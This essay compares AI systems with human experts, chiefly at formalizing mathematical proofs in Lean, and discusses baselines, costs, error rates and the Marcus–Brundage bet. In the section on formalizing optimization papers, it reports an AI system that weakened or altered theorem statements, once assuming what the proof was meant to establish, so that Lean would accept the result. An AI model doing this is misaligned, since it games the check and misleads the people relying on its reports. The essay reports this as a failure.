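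Equal time is harder to define. In the programming study, olympiad contestants had five hours a day for three tasks, whereas the AI gave a single response per run. METR says that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, so an agent can do more in an hour. If the work has a real deadline, both sides should get the same one. If the aim is to measure ability, both should get enough time that they seldom fail by running out, and the researchers should report how long each took.

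People do worse when they have little reason to try. ARC Prize paid its ARC-AGI-2 participants on much the same terms as those for ARC-AGI-3, with a $5 bonus for each puzzle they solved, and a successful solution took a median of 2.2 minutes. The bonus gave participants a good reason to solve puzzles, but also to skip the hard ones. Chollet and colleagues counted viewing a puzzle for more than five seconds as an attempt, so anyone who skipped a puzzle after that point was counted as having failed it. The participants' true ability was therefore probably somewhat higher than their scores.

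A $5 bonus would not motivate people to finish a proof that takes a week. According to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, METR has played down its data on how often people succeed because it thinks they had too little incentive to finish long tasks. The post argues that comparing machines with these imperfect human success rates is still better than requiring a fixed 50% success rate at every task length. That is reasonable, since people don't finish every long task either. But if people gave up because of the pay, their success rate is too low and machines will seem to match them too early. A fair comparison would give people as much reason to finish as they would have at work, and would tell the machine just as clearly what counts as success.

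People and machines should also get the same number of attempts, and the same rule should decide which attempt counts. ARC Prize (2025) gave both two attempts at each ARC-AGI-2 task. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models can build AI agents for businesses, had each model build an agent three times and counted the lowest score on each test question. If a solver succeeds 80% of the time and its attempts are independent, its expected score is 51% if the worst of three attempts counts, 80% if they are averaged, and 99% if the best counts. Scoring people by their best attempt and machines by their worst could therefore make two equally good solvers look very different.

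For formalization, both the people and the AI should be allowed to run Lean as often as they like, but each should submit only one version of the formal statement, which human experts have to judge.

It is hard to decide whether a model's tools count as part of the machine. Burnell and colleagues think that testers should evaluate the whole system, including built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and users get the whole system anyway. They admit that this has the awkward consequence of making the intelligence we attribute to a model depend on the software around it, which they compare to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. For example, a history quiz no longer tests a machine's memory if the machine can look up dates online. They say that, at the very least, people in the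 baseline should have the same tools as the machine.

The software around a model can greatly change its score. In early 2026, ARC Prize reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one ARC-AGI-3 game by itself and 97.1% with software that researchers had written with similar games in mind. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the software. ARC Prize concluded that such software mostly adds its designers' intelligence to the score, and excludes it from the official leaderboard. Giving a person the same help would mean giving them notes from someone who had studied the games.

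For formalization, it seems fairly clear that people and machines should both have Lean, its library and the means to search it. Whether the people should also have AI assistants depends on the purpose of the comparison. If we want to know whether a machine matches a person, they shouldn't, because the baseline would partly measure the assistants. But a mathematician deciding whether to leave a formalization entirely to a machine would want to know how it compares with an expert who uses AI, if that is how experts now work.

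### TasteVal, an expert baseline in practice

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) made most of these choices explicitly in *TasteVal*, which tests how well AI models design experiments in AI research and draw conclusions from them. Most adults couldn't do this at all, so they recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and whose research experience was directly related to the tasks.

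At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks. Before starting, the experts spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field and writing a short review of it. They then worked under the same limits as the models: 40 hours on an H100 (a chip widely used for AI) and 120 hours in total. Both the experts and the models sent descriptions of their experiments to the same AI programmer, Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the code, ran the experiments and reported the results. The experts couldn't use AI to design or interpret experiments.

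Jaffe and Sherburn took the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. They measured how much computing a model needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = computing the expert needed ÷ computing the model needed

If the best expert reached a score in 40 hours and the model reached it in 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it did better than the baseline. Claude Fable 5.1's multiplier was 1.68, but its interval was 0.76 to 3.81, so it may have been worse than the experts.

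The best-attempt rule makes the baseline stricter, especially since each model's result was an average over six runs per task. But with 24 experts and eight tasks, the baseline is the best of about three attempts per task, not the best anyone in the world could do. If you pick three people at random from a profession, the best of them will on average be at about the 75th percentile, which is between Competent and Expert on the Levels of AGI scale. The baseline also combines the work of several people, because different experts did best on different tasks.

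Every task came with a scoring program that showed the models and the experts how well they were doing, which could have changed the result of the comparison. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also tested an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, without it. The model's multiplier fell from 1.12, slightly better than the experts, to 0.54, well below them. With only four tasks, the drop wasn't statistically significant. More importantly, 0.54 compares a model working without feedback with experts who had it. Jaffe and Sherburn rightly treat it as a lower limit on how the model would compare with experts under the same conditions.

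Although computing time was equal, an expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, including salary at $119 an hour, compared with $282 for a run of Opus 5.5. For the same money, the model could have made about 30 attempts or thought for much longer between experiments. The models' higher scores didn't mean they were better at every part of the work. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

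Expert baselines like this are rare partly because they are expensive. At $9,123 per attempt, 24 attempts cost about $219,000. At the same price, having three Lean experts attempt each of the twenty papers in the bet between Marcus and Brundage would cost almost $550,000, about 25 times the two men's combined stake.

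## How well do people formalize proofs?

Comparing a machine with people who know Lean requires knowing what those people can do and how long it takes them. A small theorem is enough to see what the work involves. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes, and a modern textbook might put his argument like this:

> Given a number n, let p be a prime factor of n! + 1. If p were at most n, it would divide n!, and therefore also 1, which is impossible. So p is greater than n.

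(n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.)

### Formalizing Euclid's proof

The formalizer first has to decide what "prime" means. An easy mistake is to define it as "a number whose only divisors are 1 and itself", which makes 1 a prime. With that definition, Lean would reject the proof, because the last step needs the fact that no prime divides 1. The theorem would still be true, though, and a different proof might never expose the mistake. In practice, most people would use the good definition already in Lean's library, Mathlib.

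Next comes the formal statement. "Infinitely many" can become "for every number n, there is a prime greater than n". In Lean, the claim is

`∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p`

which reads: for every natural number n there exists a natural number p such that n is less than p and p is prime.

Then the formalizer supplies the steps that the textbook leaves out:

- n! + 1 has a prime factor, because n! is at least 1, so n! + 1 is at least 2, and every number from 2 upwards has one.
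- If p is at most n, it divides n!, because it's one of the numbers multiplied together.
- If p divides both n! and n! + 1, it divides the difference between them, which is 1.
- No prime divides 1.

Mathlib contains all these facts, but finding them and citing them by name is a large part of the formalizer's work. *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Thomas Hales, 2024), a retrospective on a much bigger project, reports that searching took up much of the time people spent on formal proofs. Hales recorded about ten thousand of his own searches.

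Lean checks the proof and marks any step that doesn't follow. The formalizer can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean will still check the rest. Formalizing Euclid's theorem is a common exercise for beginners.

### A statement that means something else

Suppose the formalizer types an arrow, which means "if … then", where the statement should have "and":

`∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, n < p → Nat.Prime p`

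This now means that for every n there is a number p such that, if p is greater than n, then p is prime. Choosing p = 0 proves it, because zero is never greater than n, so the "if" part is false and the implication is true. Lean accepts this proof, which would work even if there were no primes.

That error is a careless mistake, but a formalizer can also type exactly what the paper says and get a different meaning. Division by zero is undefined in ordinary mathematics, but Lean defines any real number divided by zero as 0, which saves people from proving that the denominator isn't zero each time they write a fraction. The convention is usually harmless, because theorems that need a non-zero denominator include that as an assumption. But it means that Lean will accept a proof that some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0, since x = 0 does, even though no such number exists in ordinary mathematics.

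In October 2026, Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology, Delhi, told The Indian Express that people can prove "junk" theorems in Lean. She concluded that a Lean proof is far from a final guarantee that the formal code means what it should.

### Kepler's cannonballs

The best-documented human project concerns the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of packing equal balls is denser than a pyramid of cannonballs. Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in 1998, but it relied on long computer calculations, and twelve referees gave up after years of trying to check it. Hales then decided to have a computer check the proof.

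Hales announced Flyspeck, the project to formalize the proof of the Kepler conjecture, in January 2003 and finished it in 2014 with teams in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi. The official account, *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015), has 22 authors. Hales estimates that the project took 20 work-years. The formalization is about half a million lines long and covers a 300-page text and three computer programs.

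Some of this work went beyond translation. Hales distinguishes "scribes", who copy the original proof faithfully, from "revisionists" like himself, who overhaul it. Every week he asked himself whether improving the mathematics or formalizing it would help more, and until shortly before the end he decided on improving the mathematics. The team corrected hundreds of small errors and replaced so much of the 1998 proof that Hales and colleagues say they can't claim to have verified the original. A strict judge of the bet between Marcus and Brundage might therefore fail Flyspeck.

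### Later projects

Around the end of 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, challenged Lean users to check a theorem about what he calls liquid vector spaces. According to slides by Lean's creator, de Moura (2025), Scholze thought it might be his most important theorem so far but still had small doubts about the proof. By May 2021 a team had confirmed the step that worried him most, with minor corrections. The project ended on 14 July 2022, a year and a half after the challenge, according to the Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022).

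Commelin and Topaz (2023), who led the project, write in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* that about a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists took part. The formalization has 90,967 lines and 2,360 definitions, according to a count in the Lean community's chat archive (2022). De Moura says the team even simplified the proof without fully understanding all of it.

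The way they split up the work made this possible. They specified what an object had to do before anyone constructed it, broke the construction into simpler parts, and did the same with each part. Someone could work on one part without understanding the others, and Lean checked that the parts fitted together.

Another project was much faster. In November 2023 Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao posted a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which says roughly that a set whose sums overlap heavily must be close to a very regular one. Tao and a group of volunteers formalized it in Lean within a month. *Autoformalization and the future of math and science*, by Shafto, who runs a programme on AI and mathematics at the US defence research agency DARPA, gives figures, apparently from this project, that show how much the informal text had left out. The formal version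 needed 39 definitions and lemmas, while the whole paper had 19. Shafto calls the project an amazing advance in collaboration but says the cost of doing the same across the literature would be prohibitive.

Kevin Buzzard's project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem is the best example of what people thought was out of reach. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Its full proof runs to 2,000–3,000 pages. Buzzard, of Imperial College London, received a five-year grant of £1 million starting in 2024. He promised only to reduce the theorem to results that mathematicians knew in the 1980s. He compares this to formalizing the decisive papers of the 1990s but not their references.

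Buzzard (2026) describes in *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* where the project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem stood that April. He had spent most of 2025 working with collaborators to show that one space of functions used in the proof is finite-dimensional. In 2026 he was lecturing on how to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s and writing out that reduction in detail on paper. Much of the formal work lay ahead. He was confident of formalizing the reduction by 2029 but couldn't see a path to formalizing the whole proof by then. Five months later Anthropic announced that Claude had formalized the whole proof in 11 days.

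These projects aren't a random sample of mathematics. Buzzard says that formalizers have always cleverly picked targets that look impressive but are within reach of existing tools. The famous early successes, including Flyspeck, formalized long proofs about elementary objects such as spheres, maps and finite groups. Failed or abandoned attempts also leave less of a record. The successes show that people can formalize some very hard proofs, but not what share of arbitrary papers they could formalize.

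### How long does a page take?

The usual measure of overhead is the de Bruijn factor, named after the Dutch mathematician who designed an early proof assistant:

de Bruijn factor = length of the formal text ÷ length of the informal text

If a 10-page proof becomes 40 pages of Lean, its length has grown by a factor of 4. People usually quote this value too, but for files compressed first so that long names and repeated phrases don't inflate the count. Flyspeck's half a million lines come to about 1,700 for each page of the text, a factor of about 40 if a printed page has 40 lines. This is too high for ordinary proofs, because many of the formal lines deal with the three computer programs, but it suggests that 4 can be much too low for a difficult project.

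The length of formal code is a poor guide to the effort of writing it. Buzzard points out that Mathlib defines the natural numbers in a couple of lines, while the definition of a Riemannian manifold (a curved space on which one can measure lengths and angles) took many months of thought, experiment and review. A good definition has to work for all the theorems people will later want to prove with it.

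*The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) quotes Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk's 2005 estimate that formalizing a page of an undergraduate textbook takes about one 40-hour week. The post assumes that a page of a research article takes 20 times as long, or 800 hours. That multiplier is a guess, and Flyspeck suggests that it's too high. At 2,000 hours a year, Flyspeck's 20 work-years are 40,000 hours, or about 133 hours for each of the 300 pages, including programs and revisions. At 800 hours per page, it would have taken 120 work-years.

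Marcus and Brundage's proof task calls for twenty papers. If each is 30 pages long, the three rates imply very different amounts of work:

| Basis | Hours per page | One paper | Twenty papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook estimate of 2005 | 40 | 1,200 hours | 12 work-years |
| Flyspeck | 133 | 4,000 hours | 40 work-years |
| Guess for research articles | 800 | 24,000 hours | 240 work-years |

Even at the lowest rate, formalizing a 30-page paper would take about seven months of full-time work. At the TasteVal experts' pay of $119 an hour, one attempt would cost about $143,000 at the textbook rate and $476,000 at Flyspeck's. The earlier figure of $550,000 for sixty attempts was therefore far too low, since it would pay for between one and four.

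The rates could be out of date, because both come from before Mathlib was large. Adam Marblestone, who sits on the board of the organisation that develops Lean, writes in Asterisk that formalizing gets faster as the library grows, since people no longer have to build everything from scratch. Hales (2026) counts nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions in Mathlib, from over 700 contributors, in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Formalizing a paper that uses only these definitions could well take less than a week per page, though it could take much longer if the library doesn't cover the paper's field.

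People also do more than the bet requires. Buzzard's result of 2025 was already known in the 1960s, so he didn't logically need to formalize it, but he wanted its key objects in Mathlib for others to use. In *FLT* (2026), his post on the machine proof, he writes that he still has work to do because he also promised additions to the library and a document for exploring the modern proof. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) argue that when nobody seriously doubts a theorem, the value of formalizing it lies entirely in what people can do with the result. They think a lousy formalization is worse than none. A baseline for the bet should count only the time people need for a correct conversion, which is probably less than they spend on work they're proud of.

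### How often do people get the statement wrong?

Only errors in the formal statement can survive Lean's check, and experts worry about them. Johan Commelin, who led the work on Scholze's theorem, has warned that a wrong definition, whether accidental or malicious, can make a proof trivial. *AlephZero and Mathematical Experience* (2023) describes how his team guarded against this by publishing, along with the proof, a "test suite" that lets readers check whether the defined objects behave as they should. For primes, such a suite might check that 7 is prime and that 1 and 9 aren't.

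Hales took a different precaution and made his statement as simple as he could. Density normally involves volumes, which need a good deal of theory to define, so he counted balls instead. For balls of radius 1, the formal statement says that for every packing there is a constant c such that, for every r of at least 1, a sphere of radius r contains at most

πr³/√18 + cr²

of the balls' centres. As r grows, the cr² term becomes negligible compared with r³, and what remains is the density of the cannonball pyramid. A mathematician can compare this with Kepler's claim in a few minutes.

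Yet the same project had a gap of this kind. Two members of the team had verified one of the computer calculations in Isabelle, while the rest of the proof was in another proof assistant, HOL Light. Someone translated the statement of the Isabelle result by hand, and HOL Light took the translation as an unproved assumption. If the translation was wrong, both programs would still accept their parts, but the parts together wouldn't form a proof. Hales calls this translation the weakest link in the entire project. He says that no program had ruled out a mistake in it, but he doesn't say that it contains one.

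It's hard to say how often people make such mistakes. The hundreds of errors that Flyspeck corrected don't help, because they were in the ordinary proof and not in the formal statements. Benchmarks like miniF2F, which consists of competition problems, and ProofNet, which consists of undergraduate exercises, are more useful. People wrote the formal statements in both by hand, and users have since found and corrected wrong ones. But the number of corrections would only give a minimum, since some errors may not have been noticed. To measure the rate, several experts would have to independently compare a large random sample of statements with the originals. If they checked only 50 statements and found 5 wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%.

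Even an accurate error rate for benchmark statements might not apply to the formalization of a research paper. Benchmark statements usually stand alone, and nobody may have tried to prove them. In a long formalization, later proofs use the earlier definitions, so a wrong definition tends to cause trouble, as when 1 counted as a prime. Nothing in the project depends on the final theorem, so a mistake in its statement can more easily go unnoticed. I therefore expect people to make fewer lasting mistakes in the middle of a big project than in a benchmark, but perhaps not in the final theorem, which readers care about most.

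### Is this the limit of human ability?

Marcus and Brundage seem to rank the proof task with a Nobel-calibre discovery, and one reason to do so is that so few people have done the task. Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) say in *Automatic Textbook Formalization* that the effort and expertise required had limited formal verification to a handful of landmark studies.

Ordinary mathematics students can learn to formalize proofs, though teaching them takes some care. *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (2022) describes a Lean course in Imperial College's mathematics department. Students start by expressing familiar mathematics in Lean and meet new mathematics only after some practice. Teaching first-year students a new concept and Lean at the same time usually went badly.

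Formalizers don't need special training in logic or programming. In *Formalising perfectoid spaces* (2019), a team used Lean to define perfectoid spaces, which are notoriously complicated objects from Scholze's work. The project was partly a test of whether people with no degree in logic or computer science could formalize something substantial, and they could, with a lot of help from people who had that background.

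Formalizing a research paper requires knowing the mathematics as well as Lean. Buzzard expected that contributors to the technical parts of his project would need to be at least PhD students in number theory. For a paper in a narrow field, there may be only a few people who know both, or nobody. This shortage is an obstacle, but many specialists could learn Lean, and the Liquid Tensor team showed that contributors don't all have to understand the whole proof.

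Of the four ways of doing a task badly, two fit formalizing best: few people have learned it, and the work is very slow. Human error matters mainly for the formal statement, and there is little sign that the task is impossible for people. In April 2026, Buzzard said it felt to him as if the community could formalize almost any known mathematics by hand, "given enough time". He is an enthusiast, and people never tested this impression on the whole of Fermat's Last Theorem. But when he wrote his grant proposal in 2023, he already thought that formalizing thousands of pages was possible, though it would take a very long time.

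The comparison with a Nobel-calibre discovery therefore seems wrong. A scientist can work for 40 years without making one, and more time wouldn't guarantee one. Formalizers start with a complete argument, can check each step, and can divide the work among as many people as they can train. More time and more people make success much more likely, as long as the published proof is right or the team can repair it.

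At Flyspeck's rate, a single expert would need 40 years, most of a career, to formalize the twenty papers in the bet. A team of 20 might finish in about two years. Passing this test would therefore take a well-funded team of specialists, and a fair comparison would have to give them those two years.

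## How do machines compare at formalization, and did their failures count?

When Marcus put the proof task on his list in May 2022, no machine came close to doing it. Researchers had just begun using language models to translate mathematics into formal language, mostly one statement at a time, in a single attempt and without error messages from a proof assistant. According to Gloeckle and colleagues, the specialized models that followed became strong at competition problems but couldn't handle projects with many interdependent files.

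By late 2026, AI systems had formalized a graduate textbook, more than two dozen research papers and the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Machines are now far faster than people at this work. It's much less clear how often they get the meaning right, partly because people checked some of these projects more closely than others.

### From single statements to whole books

Gloeckle and colleagues, most of them at Meta, had AI agents (language models that work through a task in many steps, with tools) formalize a textbook of more than 500 pages on algebraic combinatorics. The agents had little to copy from, because Mathlib contained little of the book's material and they had no internet access. In one week, about 30,000 agents running Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 130,000 lines of Lean, which covered all 340 definitions and theorems on the project's list of targets.

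The agents divided the work much as programmers do. Some wrote formal statements and put "sorry" in place of each proof, and others filled in the proofs. Two more agents reviewed each contribution. One checked whether the statements matched the book, and the other checked the quality of the code. The system added a contribution only if both approved and the whole project still compiled. In an earlier experiment, one agent had planned everything and handed theorems to helpers, which worked only for simple preprints and single chapters.

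Better organization also rescued the Fermat project. Anthropic reports that Claude's initial attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The researchers then switched to Prove2Me, a platform that Columbia University's DAPLab (2026) helped build. It keeps a map of which theorems depend on which and a plain-language description of each, so agents can choose their next task and find what others have already proved. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the run began on 7 August 2026. About 11 days later, dozens of agents had proved 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,500.

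This was clearly a translation. The agents followed a 1995 exposition of the original proof by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor. Buzzard's post *FLT* says that the formal version follows the early literature faithfully and adds nothing. The formal version covers only prime exponents from 17 upwards, but people had already formalized the smaller cases.

In November 2026 the startup Axiom Math announced that it had formalized the Stacks Project, an open reference work on algebraic geometry that mathematicians have been writing since 2005. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company says its agents turned roughly 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean. Even if every line passes Lean's check, someone still has to determine whether the formal statements match the original text.

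### What did people contribute, and what did it cost?

Gloeckle and colleagues estimate that formalizing the textbook cost about $100,000, or $200 a page, and that a team of human experts would earn at least as much for the same work. The figure is approximate because their logs didn't record how much of the text the agents reread qualified for a discount. Without any discount, the bill would have been $430,000.

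The comparison with salaries looks conservative. At the TasteVal experts' pay of $119 an hour, $200 buys about an hour and 40 minutes of work. A textbook page would cost $4,760 at the 2005 estimate of 40 hours per page, and $476 if experts today worked ten times as fast. But the $100,000 leaves out the time the researchers spent watching the run live, adjusting the instructions a handful of times, and sometimes stopping it to have other agents report on what was holding up progress.

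Anthropic says the model wrote about six billion tokens for Fermat but gives no price. The textbook run produced 561 million, so at the same total cost per token written, Fermat would have cost around $1.1 million. This is a very rough guess, because Anthropic used an internal model. Buzzard, who has £1 million for five years of work, wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than that, but it may well have spent about the same.

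People did very little of the mathematics. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher in charge, gave occasional instructions, such as to finish a particular theorem soon. Anthropic also describes a smaller experiment in which agents running on three personal subscriptions took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes.

A different textbook, on logic, took far more human work. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 to formalize it in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*. Experts on the team spent about six person-months on the project. They tracked more than 600 issues and themselves rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, unstated assumptions and core theorems. The agents often missed assumptions that the book states once and then relies on for a whole section. In one case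 they left two conditions out of a rule about "for all", and Lean accepted the rule although it allowed invalid inferences. When agents later got stuck on a theorem that used the rule, they couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong.

The Meta team used an older version of Claude, so weaker models don't explain why this book needed so much more help. The logic book may have been harder, because it gives some definitions only as diagrams and the team built the theory from scratch. Another likely reason is that Feng and colleagues looked harder for errors. Gloeckle and colleagues checked only key statements by hand, and they acknowledge that some of their formal theorems and definitions may not mean what the book says. Undiscovered errors in the combinatorics project may therefore account for some of the difference in human effort.

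Feng and colleagues also turned their finished code into a test for 17 models. Each model received a passage from the book and the Lean code it depends on, and had to write the formal version. The best model scored only 20.3%. The marking helps explain why this seems inconsistent with the other results. A program compares each answer with the experts' version and may reject a correct answer that expresses the same idea differently, so the score probably understates how often the models get the meaning right.

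### Research papers

The bet is about published papers, which are usually shorter than textbooks but explain less. In *Beyond the Library*, Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026) tested their system, Theo, on seven papers. Five came from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, and two were recent manuscripts from OpenAI. Theo formalized each paper's main theorem and its proof, and human experts confirmed that the formalizations were faithful.

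When a paper cites a result, Theo normally treats that result as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Referees do much the same, since they seldom recheck cited papers. For two of the STOC papers, Theo proved the cited results as well, so it needed no such axioms. It also found a gap in one of the published proofs.

In *PAPER2LEAN*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) formalized every definition and result in 20 mathematical optimization papers of 5 to 43 pages. They first used one AI system to build a library of background results from a textbook, then used another, GPT-5.6 Terra, to formalize the papers. All 20 projects compiled with no missing proofs.

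Four experts compared the formal statements with the papers, with two experts on each paper. They judged 473 of 494 items faithful, or 95.7%. Thirteen papers had no errors, and the other seven had 21 between them. (The team's figures for the individual papers actually add up to 24 errors in 497 items, which hardly changes the rate.)

Some errors can come from how the system handles failed proofs. If it repeatedly fails to prove a theorem and concludes that an assumption is missing, it may add one. Sometimes the paper does rely on an unstated assumption, and adding it is a correct repair. But in one case, the system assumed key facts that the proof was supposed to establish. Lean accepted the result, but the theorem was weaker than the one in the paper.

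The errors were also concentrated in a few papers, and 13 of the 20 had none. If each item had an independent 4.3% chance of being wrong, a paper with 25 items would have no errors about a third of the time, so we would expect only about seven error-free papers. Someone who needs whole papers to be right would learn little from the 95.7% alone.

We don't know whether 13 out of 20 is better or worse than a human expert would do, because nobody gave experts the same papers and counted their mistakes.

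### Finding a proof is a different task

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is the most famous machine-written Lean proof, but it doesn't show how well machines translate existing proofs into Lean. He and Claude found the argument themselves, so there was no paper for the Lean code to match, and they could try a different route when a step didn't work. A translator has to formalize the written argument or show that it's broken.

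The two tasks share some skills, since a system that can find new proofs should also be good at filling the gaps in published ones. It could even ignore a paper's argument and prove the theorem in its own way. That might satisfy a mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but the bet requires a conversion of the published proof. The experts who checked Theo confirmed that it had kept to the original strategies.

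It's also possible to find a proof without being able to explain it. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, a Fields medalist, said no human yet fully understands Alpöge's proof. Masullo's 900-page human draft would be a better test of translation once mathematicians have worked through it.

### Who checked the meaning?

The projects had very different checks:

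| Project | Who checked | What they compared or ran |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics textbook | AI reviewers, then the researchers | all contributions, then key statements only |
| Logic textbook | experts on the team | statements throughout the book |
| Theo's seven papers | human experts | main theorems, proof strategies and cited results |
| Twenty optimization papers | four experts | every item, with two experts per paper |
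| Fermat's Last Theorem | Anthropic and Buzzard | the final statement and Lean's check of the proof |
| Riemann Hypothesis | the Lean and Mathlib communities | the final statement and the proof, with several checkers |

Checking a famous theorem is easier because Mathlib already contains a formal statement of it written by other people. A program called a comparator can confirm that the new proof establishes exactly that statement. Buzzard compiled the Fermat code and ran the comparator himself. He didn't have to read 13 million lines, because if the final statement is right and every step is valid, a badly chosen definition in the middle can't make the theorem false.

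For the Riemann Hypothesis, mathematicians also tested whether Mathlib states it correctly. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) describes how Andrew Sutherland of MIT used the proof to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. If Mathlib's statement had been wrong, he would probably have got stuck. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files and confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

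A bug in Lean itself could still let a false proof through. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a tiny false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that appeared to pass. The bug was in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Using several checkers written in different programming languages reduces this risk, since they are unlikely to share a bug. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of the checkers for the Riemann proof come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

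Most research papers have no formal statement in Mathlib to compare with, so these checks aren't enough. Theo has one model translate the Lean code back into English without seeing the original, then compares the translation with the original. It also compares the code directly with the paper, and repeats both checks with a different model. When Theo needs a new definition, it tries to prove well-known facts about the defined object, much as the Liquid Tensor team did with its test suite. Feng and colleagues' system instead searches for absurd consequences of each definition.

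These methods catch many errors but not all. In the combinatorics project, agents defined the same complicated operation in two places and got it wrong both times. Some lemmas were still true under the wrong definitions, and the agents proved them. Others were false, so agents left comments and counterexamples, but none traced the problem to the definitions. In the optimization project, an AI checker approved the formal statements before the system began proving them, but the experts still found 21 errors at the end. Some of these may have been introduced later, when the system changed statements to make proofs work.

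### Twenty out of twenty

In December 2024, Marcus and Brundage originally asked for a system that could convert "arbitrary" proofs. Taken literally, that is impossible, because some published proofs are wrong. After the mathematician Daniel Litt discussed his concerns about the task's structure with Davis, who had framed it, the bettors added a footnote. The test now uses 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and the system must get all 20 right. Each paper may quote only theorems and definitions that are in existing formal libraries or that a reader could trace back to those libraries by reading at most N extra pages. The bettors haven't set N, and the judges have the final say.

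The restriction to existing libraries makes the task much easier. *The Annals Challenge*, an August 2026 post on Buzzard's Xena blog, reports that his team had written formal statements, without proofs, for about 20% of the papers in the *Annals of Mathematics* since 2020. Even for those, the team had to add many definitions to Mathlib. The Fermat proof wouldn't have qualified unless N were in the thousands. But the libraries are growing. If Axiom's version of the Stacks Project is sound and counts as an existing library, many more papers in algebraic geometry could qualify.

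The requirement of 20 out of 20 makes the task much harder. As with long runs of moves in the Tower of Hanoi, small failure rates add up. A solver that succeeds on each paper with probability q, independently of the others, passes with probability q²⁰:

| Success rate per paper | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 75% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 97% | 54% |
| 99% | 82% |

A human expert who succeeds on 95% of papers would fail this test almost two times in three. The expert would need a success rate of about 96.6% to have an even chance of passing. A machine's failure by one or two papers would therefore be poor evidence that it's worse than an expert. A pass would be much more informative, because a solver with a success rate below 86% would pass less than 5% of the time.

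Mistakes in the papers could also spoil the test. If 2% of published papers contain an error that nobody can repair, there's a one-in-three chance that a random set of 20 includes at least one such paper. The judges would have to replace that paper or give the system credit for finding the error, as Theo did with the STOC proof.

A pass mark of 18 out of 20 would be fairer if the aim is to compare a machine with experts. An expert who succeeds on 95% of papers would then pass 92% of the time, while someone who succeeds on 75% would pass 9% of the time.

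A prediction market on Marcus's original 2022 wording sets a much lower threshold than the bet. Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof* resolves to "yes" if an AI can formalize at least 75% of the proofs posted in the mathematics categories of the preprint site arXiv in 2029. Its traders have put the chance at 83%. An AI that only just met this threshold, and had the same 75% chance of success on each of the bet's papers, would have a 0.3% chance of passing the bet's test.

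But under the market's criterion, failures on papers that go beyond existing libraries still count. A system that could convert every paper within those libraries and no others would pass the bet's test but could still fail the market's. The 83% is therefore weak evidence about the chance that a system will get 20 out of 20.

### Did the failures of 2022 count?

The machines' failures counted against the claim that they matched people who formalize proofs. By July 2022, teams of specialists had finished Flyspeck and the Liquid Tensor Experiment, and no machine could do anything comparable. The models' scores on particular tests are weaker evidence because they had only one attempt and saw no error messages. Error messages alone seem unlikely to have closed such a large gap, although someone could test this by running a 2022 model on a platform like Prove2Me.

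Nearly all adults would have failed at formalization too, so the models' failures barely counted against the claim that machines matched ordinary adults, and couldn't show that the models lacked the general intelligence that ordinary people have. Marcus had better evidence for that in the models' mistakes on simple questions about everyday life.

The machines' failures were also weak evidence about what machines could do by 2029. Claude failed at Fermat when its agents were badly organized and succeeded once they had a better platform, so even a current system's failure can reflect the set-up more than the model. Marcus's 2022 prediction that AI would still be unable to do the proof task in 2029 now looks doubtful. He could still be right if "arbitrary" means nearly every paper in every field, because even in one well-prepared field, the formalizations of seven out of 20 papers contained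 at least one unfaithful statement.

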